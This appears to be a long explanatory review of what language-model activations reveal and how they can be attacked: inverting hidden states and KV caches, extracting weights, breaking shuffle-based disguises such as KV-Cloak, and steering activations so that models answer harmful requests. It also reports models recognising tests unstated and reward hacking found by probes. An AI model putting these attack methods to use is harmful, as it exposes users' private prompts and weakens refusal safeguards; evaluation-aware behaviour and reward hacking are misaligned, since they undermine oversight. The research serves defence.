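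The descriptions mention traits of the user that someone could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The descriptions had referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the behaviour to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The case shows that the method can expose an inference about a user's background, but the inference may come from a defect in training.

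Some descriptions also quote sentences from the input word for word. These quotes are relevant to whether anyone can recover text from a single vector, a question the exact reconstruction methods don't settle. The descriptions are too short to reproduce a long prompt, but a few correct sentences may be enough to harm someone. The researchers have released trained versions for several open-weight models, so an attacker who obtains vectors from one of those models wouldn't have to train anything.

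The most discussed use of the method is to study what the model's activations indicate about its own situation. During safety tests, Claude sometimes writes that it may be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in Opus 4.6's activations when the written response didn't mention a test. They generated descriptions for 50 sampled tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, compared with under 1% in ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic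 train on them.

Because nobody can check these rates against what the model actually represented, the researchers changed conditions that should raise or lower signs that the model was aware of being tested. Making prompts more realistic never raised the measured rate and often lowered it, and pushing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" moved it in the expected direction. These results are decent evidence that the method detects something real, but the percentages depend on arbitrary choices such as sampling 50 tokens. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the method found awareness less often than the model wrote about it.

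The descriptions often contain false statements, and the rate stayed roughly constant throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers also warn that the verbaliser could draw its own inferences and describe something that the activation doesn't contain. A thief with only the activations can't check details against the conversation, as an auditor who has it can. Details about a particular person are also the kind that the method most often gets wrong.

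A description that omits a trait doesn't show that the trait is absent either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether an oracle can put it into words, and studies cases where the oracle can't.

### What activations reveal about the developer's model

Many companies that build on a language model give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. The model processes these instructions along with the user's text, so its states encode both. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem applies equally to both. Because the system prompt normally comes first, an attacker who reconstructs the input from left to right would recover the system prompt before the user's text.

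Activations reveal some of the model's architecture without any analysis. The length of a residual vector is the model's width, and a full set of these vectors shows how many layers it has. The shape of the KV cache gives the number of key-value heads and the size of each. A competitor would still not know the size of the feed-forward blocks or how the developer trained the model.

Recovering a layer's weights takes more than one example. Suppose a tiny layer multiplies two inputs by unknown weights p and q and adds the results. The input (1, 1) gives 5, so p + q = 5. The input (1, 2) gives 8, so p + 2q = 8. Therefore q is 3 and p is 2. The input (2, 2) would not have helped as a second example, because it is double the first.

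A full linear layer computes y = Wx, where W is the matrix of weights. At width 4,096, each row of W has 4,096 unknowns, and each matched input and output gives one equation per row. An attacker therefore needs at least 4,096 pairs whose inputs are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y,

Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

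If the layer also adds a constant to each output, the attacker needs one more pair. Each token gives the attacker one pair, so five prompts of 1,000 tokens would provide enough pairs in theory. In practice, the attacker would need more because of rounding errors and nearly identical inputs.

An attacker who could read both the residual stream and the KV cache would have almost exactly such pairs. A layer's cached values are the rescaled residual vector multiplied by one matrix, which in Llama-3.1-8B has about 4.2 million of the model's 8 billion weights. The attacker could solve for that matrix combined with the fixed part of the rescaling. This follows from the algebra, but the attack has not been demonstrated on a commercial system.

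Residual states alone reveal much less about the weights. The difference between one layer's state and the next combines the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The attention proportions depend on products of queries and keys, and the feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to thousands of intermediate numbers that never enter the residual stream, so the equations are no longer linear in the unknown weights. They also have no unique solution, because swapping two neurons together with their weights leaves every output unchanged.

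A competitor might not need the original weights, though, because they could train their own model to reproduce the stolen states. The states provide thousands of target numbers per token at every layer, while the text provides only the next token. That should make copying more efficient, but how much more is unclear. Dong and colleagues earlier tried to make a public model imitate a private one's states, and it worked poorly, though their aim was to read prompts, not to build a rival product. Even a model's ordinary outputs can reveal some of its weights, so keeping activations secret doesn't fully protect the weights.

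### When the provider reads every user's activations

Providers have good reasons to read activations themselves. Google already runs misuse probes on Gemini. According to a second-hand account, OpenAI runs classifiers on the activations of every token its models generate. If that's right, OpenAI's monitoring covers ordinary users as well as the few who attempt something dangerous.

Reading activations can improve safety by revealing misbehaviour that the text doesn't. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task to get a good score. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open-weight models and three benchmarks, and its probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. Unlike probes,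 natural language autoencoders need far too much computation to run on every request, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read.

How much privacy users lose when a provider uses probes depends on what the provider would do otherwise. It would probably have a language model read the conversations, which is at least as intrusive. The provider also already has the text. Users lose little privacy if a probe computes one score and the software then discards the activations.

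The bigger risks come from mistakes and new uses. Suppose one user in 100 is doing something prohibited, and a probe correctly classifies 95% of those users and 95% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 95 of the 100 offenders and 495 innocent people. About five in six flagged users would be innocent, and if a flag leads to human review, somebody would read those innocent users' conversations for no good reason.

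Probes are easy to add, so a monitoring system risks being put to new uses. A system that scores activations for signs of a cyberattack could also score them for the user's age or income with a few thousand more learned numbers, and the user would not notice. Seven of the 19 participants in Chen and colleagues' study raised privacy concerns, some specifically about targeted advertising. One said they would still rather see and adjust the model's inferences about them than have those inferences hidden.

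The case for monitoring activations for serious misuse seems strong if the operator limits which traits it scores and deletes the activations quickly. The case for storing them for possible later use is much weaker, because better tools could extract more information from them.

### Are stored activations personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. Much of the debate about language models concerns people whose details appeared in the training data and may survive in the weights. Users are in a different position because their details may enter the activations through their prompts.

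In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights capture only statistical relationships between fragments of text. On this view, storing a model doesn't count as processing personal data, although the inputs and outputs of a system built on it may contain some. That December, however, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it must be insignificant.

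Nikolaou and colleagues challenge the Hamburg authority's position because users' inputs can be recovered from hidden states. This is a good argument against treating activations as anonymous, but it doesn't refute the authority's claim about weights, because recovering a prompt from its hidden states provides no way to recover a training document from the model.

The general rules seem to give a fairly clear answer for activations in most cases. If a provider stores them alongside a customer's account, they relate to an identified person whether or not anyone inverts them. If the prompt names somebody and the holder has the weights, inversion is a realistic way to identify that person. A probe's score is also information about the user, and the GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, ethnicity and religion. It also gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, which would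 matter given how often the probes are wrong.

The law is hard to apply to a company that stores somebody else's caches but has neither the weights nor the customers' names. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people concerned. A storage company could try to rely on that ruling, but its position would be weak if the caches came from an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights needed to invert them. None of these documents directly settles whether activations are personal data, so a regulator or court could still reach a different conclusion.

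## Can activations be disguised from the machine that stores or processes them?

Activations can be only partly disguised so far. Adding noise tends to ruin the model's answers before it stops an attacker, and researchers have broken several schemes that hide activations by shuffling or mixing them in secret ways. Cryptography can hide the data properly, but it is still much too slow for large models.

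The KV cache is probably the easiest target, because serving software stores it and moves it between machines. Encryption normally protects the user's connection to the service, but the cache is usually stored in memory unencrypted. Some services run the model inside a trusted execution environment but keep the cache outside it to maintain speed.

### Reading a stored cache

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who has the cache and the model's weights but can't see what happens inside the processor. A different group with the same name trained the per-token classifier. The paper tested three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, using models of up to 8 billion weights. Its main measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of two texts. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and unrelated text scored below about 0.1.

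The inversion attack undoes a matrix multiplication. A layer computes a token's value vector v by multiplying its input x by a matrix W, so if W is square and invertible,

x = vW⁻¹

In the first layer, x comes directly from the token's embedding, which identifies the token. The attack rebuilt the text perfectly from the first layer of LLaMA-7B, but produced only noise from deeper layers, where x mixes information from many tokens. In most newer models, the value vector is shorter than the input, so the equation has no unique solution. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack scored 0.07.

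A shorter value vector doesn't protect the user much, though. There are only 128,000 possible tokens, so an attacker can compute the first-layer value vector of each and look up the leaked vector in the list.

The collision attack works like vocabulary matching, except that it compares keys and values instead of hidden states. It needs only one layer's cache. The basic version accepts a candidate token if its distance from the leaked entry is unusually small compared with other candidates, and scored between 0.45 and 0.92. An attacker who can also submit known prompts and see their caches can set a better threshold. The better threshold raised the scores to between 0.98 and 1.00 on all five models whose exact weights the attacker had.

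This attack depends heavily on having the right weights, although Luo, Shao and colleagues call it universal. When they used the public Llama-3.1-8B to attack a fine-tuned version of it, the better thresholds gave 0.89 for the first layer, 0.26 for the middle one and 0.76 for the last. Using LLaMA-7B to attack LLaMA-2-7B failed completely.

In the injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and prompts it to repeat the preceding text. This requires the cache of every layer. The average score was only 0.58, but the attack did better against the fine-tuned model, scoring 0.61. So an attacker with a complete cache and slightly wrong weights might learn more by prompting the model than by matching tokens.

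### Timing and leftover memory

Someone can also learn about a prompt without reading any stored vectors. Many services respond faster when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, because they reuse the cache. An attacker can send guesses and time the responses to find out whether somebody recently sent matching text. The PromptPeek attack exploits this cache sharing.

Luo, Shao and colleagues consider timing attacks impractical against serving software that stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. The attacker has to guess a whole block before the timing changes, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^80 possible blocks. But that number applies only if the attacker knows nothing about the prompt. If the block comes from a standard form and the attacker lacks only the customer's surname, trying a list of common surnames may be enough. Giving each customer a separate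 cache removes the timing signal, but an administrator could still read the stored vectors.

A graphics processor can leak data too, if it doesn't clear its memory between programs. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let one program read what another had left in a small working memory on the same chip. Sorensen and Khlaaf used it to reconstruct a chatbot's responses. The attacker had to be able to run code on the victim's machine. They didn't find the flaw in Nvidia's chips, which run most large AI services. The four manufacturers released or announced fixes around then, so the flaw should now matter mainly on devices that never received one. AMD's planned fix was a mode that administrators have to switch on.

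### Noise, rounding and dropout

The simplest way to disguise activations is to change their values slightly. Dong and colleagues tried rounding them, setting some to zero at random (dropout), and adding noise to the input embeddings or to the hidden states. Noise had stopped their weight-based attack, but none of the four defences stopped their translation model without making the victim model much less useful. The recovered text stayed close in meaning to the original even at settings that made the victim model's answers much worse.

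*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) measures this trade-off on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It scores text recovery with ROUGE-L, which is 1 when the reconstruction has the same words in the same order. With a little noise added to the embeddings, the model was as useful as before and recovery was 0.93. Ten times as much noise reduced the model's score on a general benchmark to 6% of normal, but recovery fell only to 0.91. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the benchmark score by 8%, and recovery was 0.88. These results are for the most vulnerable of the six layers tested, so other layers may leak less.

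Noise hurts the model more than the attacker, probably because the attacker only has to pick the best-fitting token from a finite list, while every error in the model carries through all its remaining layers.

Differential privacy is a formal way to choose the amount of noise. Roughly, it guarantees that no output is more than e^ε times as likely with one input as with another, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Researchers usually aim for an ε of around 10 or less. When Luo, Shao and colleagues added noise to the cache, they had to set ε to 100 million, because at 10 million the model's accuracy was close to zero. An ε that large guarantees no privacy in practice. Even so, LLaMA-7B's score on a reading test dropped from 0.646 to zero, while the improved collision attack still recovered almost the whole prompt from the last layer's cache, with a score of 0.99.

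### Secret shuffles

Shuffling the numbers seems more promising, because the software can undo a shuffle exactly, so the model's answers stay the same. Researchers have used it as a shortcut in secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that splits data among several computers so that none of them can read it.

Suppose the secret number is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. One computer gets a random share, say 52, and another gets 55, because 52 + 55 = 107, which leaves 07. Neither computer can work out the 7 from its own share. To multiply the secret by 3, each computer multiplies its share by 3, which gives 56 and 65. These add up to 121, which leaves 21, the correct answer. Multiplying by a model's weights works the same way, but functions such as the exponentials in attention can't be calculated on each share separately. The computers have to exchange many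 messages to calculate them, and these exchanges take up most of the time.

*PermLLM* (2024) avoids much of this by showing one of the computers the actual values at these steps, in shuffled order. It reports taking three seconds per token for a model with 6 billion weights. It claims "a negligible privacy cost" but lists its non-standard security assumption as a limitation. In STIP, another scheme, the user shuffles the numbers within each embedding, and the server gets a model whose weights are shuffled to match. Centaur combines STIP's approach with secret shares, but still reveals shuffled hidden states at some steps.

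All three schemes rely on there being too many possible orderings for anyone to try them all. A vector of 4,096 numbers can be ordered in 4,096! ways, a number with about 13,000 digits, and PermLLM also shuffles the order of the tokens.

Thomas and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify the token without trying any orderings, because shuffling changes the positions of the numbers but not their values. Suppose the leaked vector is (7, 2, 5), in an unknown order, and the attacker's copy of the model produces (5, 7, 2) for "cat" and (5, 6, 2) for "dog". Sorted by size, the leaked vector and the vector for "cat" both become (2, 5, 7), while the vector for "dog" becomes (2, 5, 6), so the token is "cat".

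Shuffling the tokens' vectors among themselves doesn't help much either. The attacker still recovers the prompt from left to right, but compares each candidate token with all the remaining leaked vectors instead of only the next one. A match reveals both the token and which vector belongs at that position. With both kinds of shuffling, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 prompts perfectly, depending on the model and layer, though the prompts had at most 50 tokens.

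STIP and Centaur also hide the embedding table from the server, so the server can't immediately compute the candidates. But many models reuse that table to turn the final state into scores for the next token, and the server has a shuffled copy for that step. If a model has separate tables, the server could collect embeddings from the requests it handles.

Another argument for the two schemes was a theorem about distance correlation, a statistical measure of how closely two things are related. On average, a shuffled state has a lower distance correlation with the input than a single number computed from it at random. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number may be enough to distinguish the tokens in a finite list. The theorem also treats each token separately, while their attack uses the links between tokens.

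Combining shuffling with a little noise protected activations much better than either alone. Recovery fell to 0.07, and the model's benchmark score didn't drop. This may be a useful defence, but so far it has only been tested against an attack designed for shuffling without noise, and Thomas and colleagues say an extended attack might succeed. They also haven't broken a shuffle that can move any number to any position in the whole set of vectors.

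### KV-Cloak and repeated words

Luo, Shao and colleagues proposed a more elaborate disguise for stored caches, called KV-Cloak. Take a block of 16 tokens, whose value vectors form the 16 rows of a matrix V. The released code stores

C = SP(VM + A)

M is a secret matrix that mixes the numbers within each row. P puts the rows in a new random order for each block. S is another secret matrix that mixes the rows with each other. A adds a marker to one row so that the legitimate software can work out how to undo the disguise.

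If S and M were the only protection, an attacker could solve for them by submitting chosen prompts, much as someone could solve for a layer's weights from matched inputs and outputs. The fresh shuffle is meant to prevent this by hiding which row is which. A block of 16 rows has 16! orderings, about 2.1 × 10^13.

KV-Cloak's developers tested it against three attacks of their own. With KV-Cloak in place, the text these attacks recovered was no closer to the original than random text, and the model's accuracy did not fall. KV-Cloak took about 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, compared with 3 seconds for AES, the standard encryption method. The AES figure seems high. Server processors have built-in instructions that can encrypt a gigabyte in under a second, so a better implementation would probably narrow the gap.

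The estimated security was also weak for small blocks. For a block of b rows of d numbers each, the paper's formula for the work needed to find the secrets is (b²d + bd²) × b!. For 16 rows of 128 numbers, this is about 6 × 10^18 operations. If that figure is taken literally, one data-centre graphics processor could do the work in a few days, though 32 rows would make it infeasible.

*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around the shuffle that also works for larger blocks. The attacker submits a prompt that repeats a single word. In the first layer, a value vector depends only on its token, so all the rows of a block are identical and reordering them changes nothing.

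A block of three rows shows what is left. If the rows are p, q and r, there are six possible orders. If all three are p, there is only one. Adding a marker m to one of them gives three:

- p + m, p, p
- p, p + m, p
- p, p, p + m

By the same reasoning, a block of 16 identical rows with one marker has only 16 distinguishable states, although the software still chooses among 16! orderings. KV-Cloak's designers added the marker partly because they had noticed that repeated tokens would defeat the shuffle. A different marker on every row would restore all 16! states, but that alone wouldn't prove the scheme secure.

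The marker also helps the attacker find the secrets. If C_i and C_j are the stored blocks with the marker in positions i and j, subtracting one from the other cancels everything that comes from the repeated word:

C_i − C_j = (s_i − s_j)aᵀ

where s_i and s_j are columns of S and a is the marker's row of numbers (the ᵀ means that it is written as a row). By comparing these differences, the attacker can work out the marker and S. The attacker knows the repeated word's original value vector, and M has a restricted form in KV-Cloak, so M follows as well. The attacker needs about 54 blocks on average to see all 16 states. A repeated-word prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials, while one of 1,024 tokens was enough in 60.

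With these secrets, the attacker can undo the disguise on other people's blocks and look up each row in a table of first-layer value vectors. Yi and colleagues tested this on 3,000 real prompts, and their detailed results list eleven models and thirteen configurations (the abstract says nine and eleven). Decoding on a graphics processor, they recovered 100% of the tokens in complete blocks, or 116,571,072 tokens counted across all attention heads and repeated runs. The attack also worked on caches from a running copy of vLLM, a widely used serving program.

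This recovers which tokens each block contains and how many times each occurs, but not their order within the block. A language model used to restore the order put only 29% of tokens in the right position and got one of 602 prompts completely right. But a 16-token block is short enough that a reader can guess a lot from its unordered words.

In another test, the attacker knew everything in a request except one sensitive value, such as a password or card number, and had a list of 100 candidates. Based on the recovered tokens, the right candidate ranked first in 95 of 100 invented requests and tied for first with one other in the remaining five, giving an expected accuracy of 97.5%. Without a list, an attacker would find a card number much harder to identify, because its digits could be in many different orders.

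The attacker needs a public copy of the model and read access to the protected caches of both their own prompts and the victim's. Both sets of caches must also use the same secrets (S, M and marker). KV-Cloak's released code generates these once and reuses them, but Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services share them between customers. When they changed the secrets without recalibrating the attack, recovery fell to 0.4%. Recalibrating restored it to 100%. Separate secrets for each customer would therefore block this attack, as long as the attacker couldn't submit prompts under the victim's secrets.

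KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability on 17 November 2026. Yi and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption for stored caches instead. They found the same collapse in the number of states in PermLLM and in Thomas and colleagues' implementation of sequence shuffling, but didn't go on to recover prompts from either.

A related line of work changes the data and the model's weights together so that the changes cancel out, as STIP does. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) cites both the attack on shuffled states and research on breaking substitution ciphers by machine. The cipher research is relevant because if a scheme always gives a token the same disguise, common words remain common, and an attacker can identify them by their frequencies. So a large number of possible keys is no better evidence of security here than a large number of orderings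 was for KV-Cloak.

### Giving each machine only part of the prompt

*Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, instead proposes splitting the prompt's tokens among machines so that no single machine sees enough of the prompt to rebuild it. The hidden states keep their real values. Only attention needs data from several tokens at once. For that step, additional machines each combine the queries from one group of tokens with the keys and values from another, then send back partial results, which the first set of machines combines into the exact answer.

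Suppose a machine has the states of tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8. To use the state of token 7, it has to guess tokens 3 to 7 together, since that state depends on all of them. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 10^27 possibilities.

However, this again counts every possibility, not just those an attacker would try. Thomas and colleagues' earlier attack, which tried likely tokens first, needed only about 100 attempts per token on average. At that rate, a gap of five tokens would take very roughly 10^10 attempts, which a determined attacker might manage. The wider gaps in their tests look much safer. With eight machines that each take runs of eight tokens, the attacker would have to guess 57 tokens at once.

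They also trained a model to fill in the missing text from one machine's states. It reached a ROUGE-L of 0.70 with four machines and single tokens, and 0.22 with eight machines and runs of eight tokens. But average scores can hide serious leaks, because each machine receives the embeddings of its own tokens before the first layer and can read them directly. A run of eight may contain someone's full name or phone number. Longer runs make the rest of the prompt harder to guess but expose longer passages. If the machines' operators pool their states, they can reconstruct the full set.

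Splitting the data may protect less in models with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of the conversation that replaces some or all of the KV cache. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), an attacker who saw a random 0.149% of this state in a Granite model identified a private condition mentioned in the conversation 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. Cascade has a different design, but the result is a reason not to assume that a small fragment is harmless.

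### What cryptography costs

Secure multiparty computation without shortcuts never reveals the hidden values to a machine that isn't authorized to see them. With homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the data and keeps the key, and the server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without being able to read them. Functions that aren't made up of additions and multiplications have to be approximated, which is slow and can make the answers slightly worse.

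The table compares these methods with Cascade. The times for Cascade and multiparty computation come from Cascade's developers, who ran BERT-Large, a small language model from 2018, on a 128-token text. Without protection, this took 0.27 seconds.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, split eight ways | None proven; resists the attacks its developers tried | The machines don't pool their data | 1.6 seconds and 0.2 GB of traffic, on 18 machines |
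| Secure multiparty computation (Puma) | Provable secrecy | The parties don't collude, and they follow the protocol | 74 seconds and 27 GB of traffic |
| Homomorphic encryption | Provable secrecy | The encryption scheme is secure and only the user has the key | Roughly 10,000 times as slow as unprotected computation |

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) cite the last figure, an estimate from another survey, in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They also reviewed 62 cryptographic systems and found only one pair, out of 1,891 possible pairs, whose published results they could compare directly. That pair was a system and its deliberate reimplementation. Comparison is difficult partly because some papers leave out preparation time or assume a much faster network than users would have. It's therefore hard to say which cryptographic system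 is fastest, but these differences are too small to explain the gap between all of them and ordinary computation.

Model size is the bigger obstacle. Puma takes about five minutes for one pass through Llama-2-7B with a 128-token prompt. The largest model in Das and colleagues' review has 13 billion weights, while many commercial models have hundreds of billions or more. Das and colleagues project that a model with 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours of computing for each token, plus terabytes of traffic for the initial setup. At one minute per token, a 500-token answer would take more than eight hours, which might be acceptable for a few very sensitive documents but is too slow for conversation.

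Even with these methods, the server may see how long the prompt and the answer are. Some papers treat this as a leak and others don't. Most of the systems also assume that every party follows the protocol, so they keep a curious operator from reading the data but don't protect the user from an operator who changes the computation.

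## What changes when someone edits activations while a model runs?

Someone who edits a model's activations can change the tone, language or content of its answers, and make it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In tests on open-weight models, refusals weakened even when the edit was random or had a harmless purpose. The effect ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, and researchers disagree about the cause.

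### The arithmetic of an edit

Suppose a toy model's state at one token is h = (1, 0.5, 2), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for a formal tone. The squares of the numbers in v add up to 1, which makes it a unit vector. As with a linear probe, a dot product gives the state's score along that direction:

h·v = 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 1

The most common edit is addition. The software adds a multiple of the direction to the state before the next layer uses it:

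h′ = h + av

With a = 2, the new state is (2.2, 2.1, 2) and its score is 3, so the later layers receive a more formal state. A negative a would make it less formal. Researchers call v a steering vector. They often find one by running the model on two sets of texts, such as formal and informal ones, and subtracting one set's average state from the other's.

Projection removes the direction from the state:

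h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the example, this gives (0.4, −0.3, 2), which has a score of 0. This direction no longer carries information about the tone, though other parts of the state may still do so.

Replacement overwrites some or all of the numbers, often with values from a different prompt. If the new state is (3, −1, 0.5), the formality score is still 1, but everything else has changed. The earlier edit that made the model write "lie" instead of "truth" replaced the values of three neurons.

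Once the software stops applying an edit, the model behaves normally again in new conversations. The effect may last longer within the same conversation, because the cache can still hold keys and values that the model computed from edited states.

### How a harmless edit can have side effects

Suppose another direction, w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), stands for long answers. The original state scores 1.9 along it. After the edit for formal tone, the score is 2.86, although nobody meant to change the length. The general rule is

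(h + av)·w = h·w + a(v·w)

For unit vectors, v·w is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is 0.48, so an edit with a = 2 adds 0.96 to the score for length. If this model wrote long answers whenever that score was above 2.5, the edit would make its answers longer as well as more formal.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to refusals. If a model refuses when its state scores high enough for harmfulness, an edit made for another purpose may lower that score enough that the model complies with a harmful request.

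Editing one trait can affect another even when their directions are at right angles, because the later layers are not linear and may turn a change in one direction into a change in another. A steering vector may also affect traits other than the intended one. For example, if a formality vector was made from formal texts that were mostly business letters, it may push the model towards business as well as formality.

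### How researchers tested refusals

As early as November 2023, Haoran Wang and Kai Shu described the Trojan Activation Attack, in which an attacker adds malicious steering vectors to a running model that its developer has trained to be safe. Much of the later work studies edits that nobody intended as attacks.

Four studies added different kinds of vectors to models' activations and measured the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, used random vectors and vectors for harmless concepts. Xiong and colleagues used vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used vectors for traits and attitudes. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering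 Induces Emergent Misalignment*, used vectors taken from models fine-tuned on one narrow task.

| Study | Models | Harmful requests | Rate without edits | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1, from 3B to 70B | 100 from JailbreakBench | 0% | Qwen3-8B |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B | 400 from HarmBench | 0% and 2% for the two Llama models | A classifier based on Llama-2-13B |
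| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B | 100 from JailbreakBench | Varies; 4% for Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3.5 at 4B, 9B and 27B, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B | 313 from StrongREJECT and 300 from HEx-PHI | 0% to 4.3% | GPT-4o-mini |

The rates in these studies aren't directly comparable, partly because edits can make a model incoherent and the researchers treated incoherent answers differently. Suppose a model gives 8 harmful answers, 20 incoherent ones and 72 refusals. Korznikov and colleagues would report a rate of 8% because they count incoherent answers as safe, while Li and colleagues would report 10% because they exclude them. Excluding them made little difference to Li and colleagues' results, since fewer than 5% of answers were incomprehensible in nearly all of their tests. Cao and colleagues count a harmful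 answer only if it scores above 50 out of 100 for coherence. Xiong and colleagues use a classifier to check whether an answer is harmful and relevant to the request, but their main results include no separate measure of fluency.

All four groups used a model to judge the answers. People who checked the judge in Korznikov and colleagues' study agreed with 94% of its "unsafe" verdicts.

### Random vectors and harmless concepts

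Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 random vectors on each of the 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%, although both had refused every request without edits. Llama's rate was 13% for fraud and deception, but only 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. The edits hardly affected Llama's general ability, with its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, falling by less than 1%.

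*The Rogue Scalpel* reports in its abstract that random vectors raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same range, but the first version of the paper, from September 2025, had 2% to 27%. Compliance went above 13% in two other tests, which looked for the edit strengths that produced the most compliance, whereas the main test used moderate ones. In one, Llama-3.1-8B complied with a single request 18% of the time under the strongest edits. In the other, Korznikov and colleagues report that a special vector reached 50.4% on Llama-3.1-70B, double the rate for random vectors, which implies about 25% for the random ones.

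Vectors made by combining random ones raised compliance about fourfold on average. On Falcon3-7B, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, but the method worked poorly on Qwen2.5-32B.

If someone steers Llama for a harmless reason, the 4.6% rate means that about one harmful request in 22 would get through. An attacker who can edit activations could keep trying with different vectors. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed about 61% of the time. The real figure would depend heavily on the request, since some categories hardly ever got through.

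Korznikov and colleagues also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many directions, or features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Goodfire trained this one for Llama-3.1-8B, intending it for safe and interpretable steering. Yet 817 of the 1,000 features tested made the model comply with at least one harmful request, and 353 made it comply with at least five. One feature made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it answer a request that it had refused.

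The figure of 817 is less surprising given that the average feature worked on 4.6 of the 100 requests, the same average as for random vectors. Under identical conditions, however, features raised compliance with one request by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did, so their harmless labels didn't make them safer than random vectors.

The effect also appeared outside the researchers' own software, in Goodfire's public interface, which let customers steer Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with a harmless feature at its default settings led the model to answer harmful requests. In one case, the model first said it wouldn't write a scam email and then wrote one. These were only examples, so they don't show how often this would happen.

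### When the developer does the steering

Xiong and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only send prompts and can't edit activations. The developer adds the same steering vector to the model's activations on every request. One of their vectors makes the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, and another makes it answer in JSON, a format that other software can read.

Both vectors did what the developer would want, but they also made the models comply with more harmful requests. The JSON vector raised the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and it raised harmful compliance from 0% to 11.5%. The trade-off was much worse for the other vector, which cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero but raised harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%.

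Steering also helped attackers who used software to rewrite their prompts. One program succeeded on 77% of requests against the original Llama-2-7B, 88.75% when the model was steered with the JSON vector, and 95% when it was steered with the vector against refusals. Two other programs also did better against the steered model, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two requests.

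*Steering Externalities* later appeared at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, with an abstract that extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning. In this version, Xiong and colleagues also softened their main claim from saying that harmless steering "systematically erodes" a model's safety margin to saying that it "can erode" it.

Some researchers think steering weakens refusals largely by changing the first few words of an answer. Models usually refuse with a stock opening, such as an apology. If an edit makes that opening less likely, the model may start to answer and then continue, because each token depends on those before it. This explanation is unproven, but it fits the finding that, in two models, steering changed the probabilities most for the first few tokens, especially with harmful requests.

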